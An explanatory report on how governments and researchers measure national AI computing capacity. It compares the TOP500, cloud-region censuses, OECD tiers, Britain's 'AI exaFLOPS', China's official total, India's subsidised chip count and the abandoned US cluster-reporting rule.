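A government measuring its AI computing capacity has to separate AI from other computing. Google told researchers that machine learning used less than 15% of its energy between 2019 and 2021, and a large cloud company estimated that its business customers spent 7–10% of their computing budgets on AI. At those rates, a government that counted all its data centres as AI capacity would have overstated that capacity roughly tenfold. AI's share has surely risen, so the correction would have to change every year.

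Without better data, the OECD used the TOP500 as a stand-in. In November 2022, China had 32% of the listed machines and the United States 25%, but the United States had 44% of the total speed and China 11%. The OECD warned that the list does not show which machines are suited to AI, and that ten machines are not equivalent to one machine with the same total speed, because a single job can't run across all ten.

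The expert group also surveyed people about their own organisations. Of the 118 who completed the survey, 27% said their organisation measured its AI compute, 22% said it used some metrics but not regularly, 31% said it did not measure it, and the rest did not know. The survey therefore does not show what share of countries measured their capacity. The claim about countries seems to rest on the group's review of existing statistics and national plans.

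### A census of cloud regions

Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft rent out computers in cloud regions, each a group of linked data centres near a particular city. Customers choose which region to use. The companies' websites list the regions and the kinds of chip available in each, so researchers can count them without the companies' help.

*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) surveys the cloud regions of six companies: Amazon, Microsoft and Google from the United States, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China. In October 2023 the six had 187 regions in 39 countries, counting Hong Kong separately. The researchers checked each region for NVIDIA's V100, A100 and H100 chips, released in 2017, 2020 and 2023, and for two versions NVIDIA made for China. They found at least one of these chips in 101 regions.

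They then sorted countries by what those chips are good for.

| Category | Best chip in the country's cloud regions | Countries | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute North (can train models) | A100 or H100 | 17 | United States, China, India, Ireland |
| Compute South (better suited to running them) | V100 | 13 | Brazil, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan |
| Compute Desert | None | All others | Finland, Norway, United Arab Emirates |

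China had more regions with AI chips than the United States, 27 to 22. But eight of the nine regions with H100s were American, and the ninth was in the Netherlands. Most of China's regions offered only V100s, largely because of American export controls. (The paper's total of 11 regions with AI chips for the European Union is too high. Its own figures for the member countries add up to nine.)

The division between North and South reflects how modern a country's chips are more than what they can do. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 10,000 V100s, so a region with enough V100s could train a large model, though not one that would have been competitive in 2023.

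A more serious weakness is that the census counts a region with 50 H100s the same as one with 50,000. Lehdonvirta and colleagues tried to fill this gap by interviewing ten experts, three of them from large cloud companies, but none would give numbers. They generally agreed that American regions had more chips of any given type than regions elsewhere. The count therefore probably understates the American lead by an unknown amount.

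The census also leaves out Google's own TPU chips, government supercomputers and private clusters such as Meta's. Finland had one of the world's ten fastest supercomputers in November 2022, but the census places the country in the Compute Desert because its only cloud region had none of the chips the census counted.

The public cloud is still worth studying because start-ups and universities can rent its chips, whereas they can't use Meta's. Location also affects who can regulate AI. Lehdonvirta told TIME that a government can enforce its rules on infrastructure on its own territory. The census is a good guide to whether a company can rent modern AI chips in its own country, but it measures the country's total capacity poorly.

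### Location, owner and chip maker

The same three researchers, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, published a larger study, *AI Compute Sovereignty*, in June 2025. It added the European companies Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud, which brought coverage to about 70% of the global public cloud market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports the main results.

| | October 2023 census | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
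| Cloud companies | 6 | 9 |
| Cloud regions | 187 | 225 |
| Regions with AI chips | 101 | 132 |
| Countries with AI chips | 30 | 33 |
| Countries with chips suited to training | 17 | 24 |
| Regions with AI chips: United States | 22 | 26 |
| Regions with AI chips: China | 27 | 22 |
| Regions with AI chips: European Union | 9 | 27 |

Growth does not account for all the differences between the two columns. Europe's total tripled partly because the second study included three European companies. In 2023 Argentina, Chile and Peru each had a region with V100s, but in the 2025 study Brazil was the only South American country with AI chips. Cloud companies may have retired their old V100s, or the researchers may have changed what they counted. Either could also explain why China's total fell.

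The 2025 study compares countries by how much AI compute is on their territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips. Thirty-three countries have some AI compute on their territory. In the study's data, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have cloud companies of their own. Most countries depend on NVIDIA, whose chips come mainly from factories in Taiwan. A government that attracts an American data centre therefore gains compute on its territory without reducing its dependence on foreign cloud companies or chip suppliers.

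The result for owners depends on which companies the researchers included. The researchers acknowledge that smaller local companies may add meaningful capacity in their home markets. For example, most of the chips in India's official count belong to Indian companies outside the nine.

### The OECD's current figures

The OECD adopted this method in October 2025, when it published a working paper by Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues, *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* gives the 2023 census figures for OECD members as its first results. Thirteen members had cloud chips suited to training, four had only chips suited to running models, and 21 had none. The article also counts 101 regions in OECD countries, including those without AI chips. By coincidence, the census found 101 regions with AI chips worldwide.

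The OECD now collects the data automatically from the software interfaces of Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Exoscale, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba, and plans to add other cloud companies, including Huawei and Oracle. It counts availability zones, the smaller units into which companies divide their cloud regions, rather than the regions themselves. It sorts chips into four tiers. Chips in the first tier can train, adapt and run models, those in the second can adapt and run them, those in the third can only run them, and those in the fourth are no use for AI. Each zone gets the tier of its best chip.

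The tiers are broad. The top one includes NVIDIA's A40, which reaches about 150 teraflop/s at 16 bits, and the B200, which is about 15 times as fast. A zone needs only one chip of either kind to qualify.

The OECD also publishes each tier's share of a country's zones, which doesn't measure size. A country whose only zone has a few A40s would have 100% of its zones in the top tier, while a country with 80 zones, 40 of them full of B200s, would have 50%. The OECD warns that its data show availability and not scale, and it hopes to add estimates of energy use and data centre capacity.

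### Britain's "AI exaFLOPS"

British governments have for years used the TOP500 to judge the country's position in computing. The UK government's *Large-scale computing* (2021) reported that Britain had 12 machines on the list, which made up 2.4% of the systems and 1.4% of the total performance. The highest-ranked, at the Met Office, was 37th.

Two years later, the UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023) warned that Britain had only 1.3% of "the global compute capacity" and no machine in the top 25. The 1.3% is almost certainly a share of the TOP500's total speed, since it is so close to the earlier 1.4%. Britain's share had slipped even though it now had 15 machines on the list, three more than in 2021.

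The TOP500 leaves out most commercial machines, so calling this a share of global capacity was wrong. But the review was mainly about whether British researchers had good enough public computers, and the list was a reasonable guide to that. The panel, led by the AI researcher Zoubin Ghahramani, recommended an exascale machine and more AI chips for researchers.

The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) uses a different unit, "AI ExaFLOPS". It promises to expand the AI Research Resource, a group of public machines for AI research, from 21 AI ExaFLOPS in 2025 to 420 by 2030. It explains the unit by saying that a billion people with calculators would need 665 years to do what the machines can do in a second. It does not give the precision of the calculations.

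Most of the capacity in 2025 came from Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 NVIDIA chips, each with the same arithmetic speed as an H100.

| How one measures Isambard-AI | Exaflop/s |
|---|---|
| Theoretical, 8-bit, skipping zeros | 21.6 |
| Theoretical, 8-bit | 10.8 |
| Theoretical, 16-bit | 5.4 |
| Measured on HPL, 64-bit | 0.22 |

Only the first row matches the government's figure. That row uses NVIDIA's most favourable assumption, and its precision is so low that the billion people could do most of the arithmetic without calculators.

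By the same standard, 420 AI exaFLOPS would be about 106,000 H100s, or roughly half of Colossus. The twentyfold increase is meaningful if the government measures both years the same way. But it has not committed to a precision, and NVIDIA's newer chips are at least twice as fast at 4 bits as at 8. Counting 4-bit operations in 2030 would let the government reach its target with at most half as many chips.

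The roadmap also has a target for the whole country, including private companies. Britain wants at least 6 gigawatts of AI-capable data centre capacity by 2030, about three times what it had in 2025, according to RCR Wireless' *UK sets 6 GW target for AI-capable DC capacity by 2030*. If the public machines in the AI Research Resource were 106,000 H100s, they would need about 185 megawatts, including cooling, or 3% of the target.

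Power is easier to check than AI exaFLOPS because electricity companies know how much they can supply to a site. But "AI-capable" describes the building, which may hold other computers or stand empty. Soon after the roadmap came out, the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, judged Britain unlikely to reach 6 gigawatts by 2030 at the current pace of construction.

The TOP500 still features in British policy. The UK government expects a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh, due in 2027, to have enough capacity to rank among "the top 5 supercomputers of today". Eagle ranked fifth when the government published this in July 2025, but a machine only slightly faster than Eagle would have ranked seventh in November 2026.

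### China's national total

China publishes an official total for national computing capacity, which few other governments attempt. Officials put it at 180 exaflop/s at the end of 2022, 230 a year later and 280 at the end of 2024. In a 2023 plan, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and other agencies set a target of more than 300 by 2025.

The total counts theoretical speed at 32 bits. A 2021 ministry plan is consistent with this, since it equates one exaflop/s with about five Tianhe-2A supercomputers. Each Tianhe-2A has a peak of about 100 petaflop/s at 64 bits, so five reach about half an exaflop/s. Such machines are typically twice as fast at 32 bits, so five would reach about one exaflop/s.

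The official total of 280 exaflop/s includes ordinary servers in data centres as well as AI clusters and supercomputers. Officials classed 90 exaflop/s as "intelligent" computing, meaning chips for AI. The other two thirds or so comes mostly from ordinary servers, which handle tasks such as payments and video.

China's 18 machines on the November 2026 TOP500 have a combined HPL score of 2.4 exaflop/s. This is less than 1% of the official total, but that ratio doesn't measure the list's share of China's computing power because the two figures aren't comparable. The HPL score is a measured 64-bit speed for a few machines that can each work on one problem, while the official total is a theoretical 32-bit speed for servers all over the country, most of which never work together. Even LineShine would add only about 5.5 exaflop/s, or 2%, to the official total.

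The official figures are also hard to compare with each other. In 2025 the ministry began to report intelligent computing at 16 bits, and its figure rose from 90 exaflop/s at the end of 2024 to 748 at the end of March. Nearly all of this increase comes from the change of precision, because AI chips are much faster at 16 bits than at 32 (NVIDIA's A100 is 16 times as fast). IDC's 16-bit estimate for the end of 2024 was already 725 exaflop/s, so real growth over those three months was probably a few percent.

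The agreement with IDC makes the 16-bit figure more believable, but both may draw on the same sales data. The Chinese government doesn't publish a list of the machines included in its total. Chinese officials also say that the country ranks second in the world, but the United States has no official total to compare with China's.

### India's subsidised chips

India's government measures its AI computing capacity by counting chips. In March 2024 it approved the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme with a budget of about ₹10,372 crore (roughly $1.25 billion), and set out to make at least 10,000 AI chips available to start-ups, researchers and public bodies. Private companies own the chips and offer them at agreed prices, and the government pays up to 40% of an approved user's bill.

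The first round of bids, in January 2025, produced 18,693 chips, including 12,896 H100s and 1,480 H200s. By August 2025 the total had passed 38,000.

Unlike AI exaFLOPS, a count of chips is easy for the public to understand, and officials can't inflate it by choosing a lower precision. But it counts every chip equally, even though NVIDIA's H100 is about 15 times as fast as its small T4 at 16-bit precision.

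India's count also consists of chips that bidders had promised to supply, and not all of them were running when the government announced them. The minister in charge said in January 2025 that about 10,000 of the first 18,693 were ready for use. The H100s and H200s in that round have a combined 16-bit speed of 14.2 exaflop/s, about the same as the part of Eagle that Microsoft tested in 2023. Eagle's chips worked together on one problem, but no one could use all of India's to train a single model because they are spread across several companies' data centres.

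The count works well as a measure of how much computing the government has arranged for its users. It understates the national total because it leaves out chips that companies in India use themselves or rent out at full price. Lehdonvirta and colleagues found three cloud regions in India with AI chips in 2023, before the programme began.

### The American attempt at mandatory reporting

The United States came closest to making companies report their clusters. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. Under the order, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster would have to report its existence, location and total computing power.

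Until the Commerce Department chose its own definition, a cluster counted if it met three conditions:

1. Its machines were in a single data centre.
2. The network connecting them ran at more than 100 gigabits per second.
3. It had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI, which is 100 exaflop/s.

The order did not specify the precision of those operations. Reaching the threshold of 10^20 operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits, or about 50,500 at 8 bits. The first half of Colossus, with 100,000 H100s, would therefore have fallen just below the threshold for the requirement at 16 bits but been almost twice the threshold at 8 bits.

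BIS, the Commerce Department's export control office, proposed a permanent rule in September 2024. Companies would report every quarter, and BIS would then send them questions to answer within 30 days. BIS kept the threshold of 10^20 operations per second but raised the network speed to 300 gigabits per second. It dropped the requirement that a cluster be in a single data centre, so one spread over several buildings could count. It also excluded speeds that assume the chip skips zeros, and excluding them would have halved a figure like Britain's. The proposal still did not specify how many bits the numbers in each calculation should have.

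BIS expected at most 15 companies to pass the thresholds for clusters or for AI models. It wanted to know about the most powerful systems, so the rule would have been a poor measure of national capacity. For example, a company with ten separate clusters of 60,000 H100s would report none of them if speed were measured at 16 bits, because each reaches only 59 exaflop/s, although together they have three times the speed of the full Colossus. At 8 bits, each cluster reaches 119 exaflop/s, and the company would report all ten.

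The rule would have applied to American companies and to anyone located in the United States, so it combined ownership with location. It would have covered both an American company's cluster in Norway and a Norwegian company's cluster in Texas. The government would have known the true figures for at least the largest clusters, and if officials had published a total, researchers could have checked Epoch AI's estimates against it.

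President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before BIS finalized the rule. BIS had run a pilot survey in 2024 but did not publish the results.

Later American rules have used parts of the idea for other purposes. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, keeps the order's threshold of 10^26 training operations for AI models but has none for clusters. BIS's export rule of November 2026 has a much lower threshold, but it applies to data centres that serve companies from embargoed countries, so it would not produce a national total either.

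The European Union already requires reports from far smaller sites. Since 2024, operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, about the power that 345 H100s would use, have had to send figures to a European database every year. The aim is to save energy, so the reports cover electricity, water and general server capacity, but not the number of AI chips. Adding a question about chips would be simpler than setting up a new register, though it would make the database more sensitive.

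### How the official measures compare

| Measure | Unit | Machines included | Credited by | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British review, 2023 | Share of TOP500 speed | Machines whose owners submit them | Location | Owners run the test and publish the score |
| Oxford census, 2023 and 2025 | Cloud regions, by best chip | Chips for rent from six, then nine, companies | Location; in 2025 also owner and chip maker | Anyone can check the type of chip, but not the number |
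| OECD data | Availability zones, by best chip | Chips for rent from seven companies | Location | As above |
| British roadmap, 2025 | "AI exaFLOPS", apparently 8-bit and skipping zeros | Public machines for AI research | Public programme | Chip counts are public, the method is not |
| Chinese total | Exaflop/s, 32-bit, theoretical | Ordinary servers, AI clusters and supercomputers | Location | No public list of machines |
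| Indian count | Chips | Private chips in a subsidy programme | Location | Government contracts with the owners |
| American proposal, 2024 | Operations per second, precision not fixed | Clusters above 10^20 | Location or American owner | Compulsory reports to the government |

The official figures that are easiest to verify cover the fewest machines. China's total covers the most, but outsiders can't verify it. Compulsory reporting could produce figures that are both comprehensive and verifiable, since a government can inspect sites and punish false reports, but no government in the table has used it for AI chips.

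International indices published in 2026 do not fill the gap in measuring AI computing capacity. The OECD.AI Index, launched in February 2026, combines existing OECD indicators with new ones to track how well governments follow the OECD's recommendations on AI (OECD, 2026). Because the index is a composite, a country's score can rise through changes in policy or workforce while its computing capacity stays the same. Two well-known earlier rankings of countries' readiness for AI, from Tortoise Media and Oxford Insights, drew on TOP500 data, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access* (2023).

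*The Rise of Sovereign AI* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), counts projects instead. It tracks more than 170 national projects to build AI infrastructure or models. This count gives a small cluster the same weight as a huge one, but it also records who is involved, which the official figures mostly don't. More than three fifths of the projects disclose a foreign partner, and four fifths of those have at least one American partner. American companies therefore take part in about half of all the projects that governments present as their own national AI capacity. The share with no disclosed foreign partner has risen from 31% to 37% since CNAS first released the index in April 2026.
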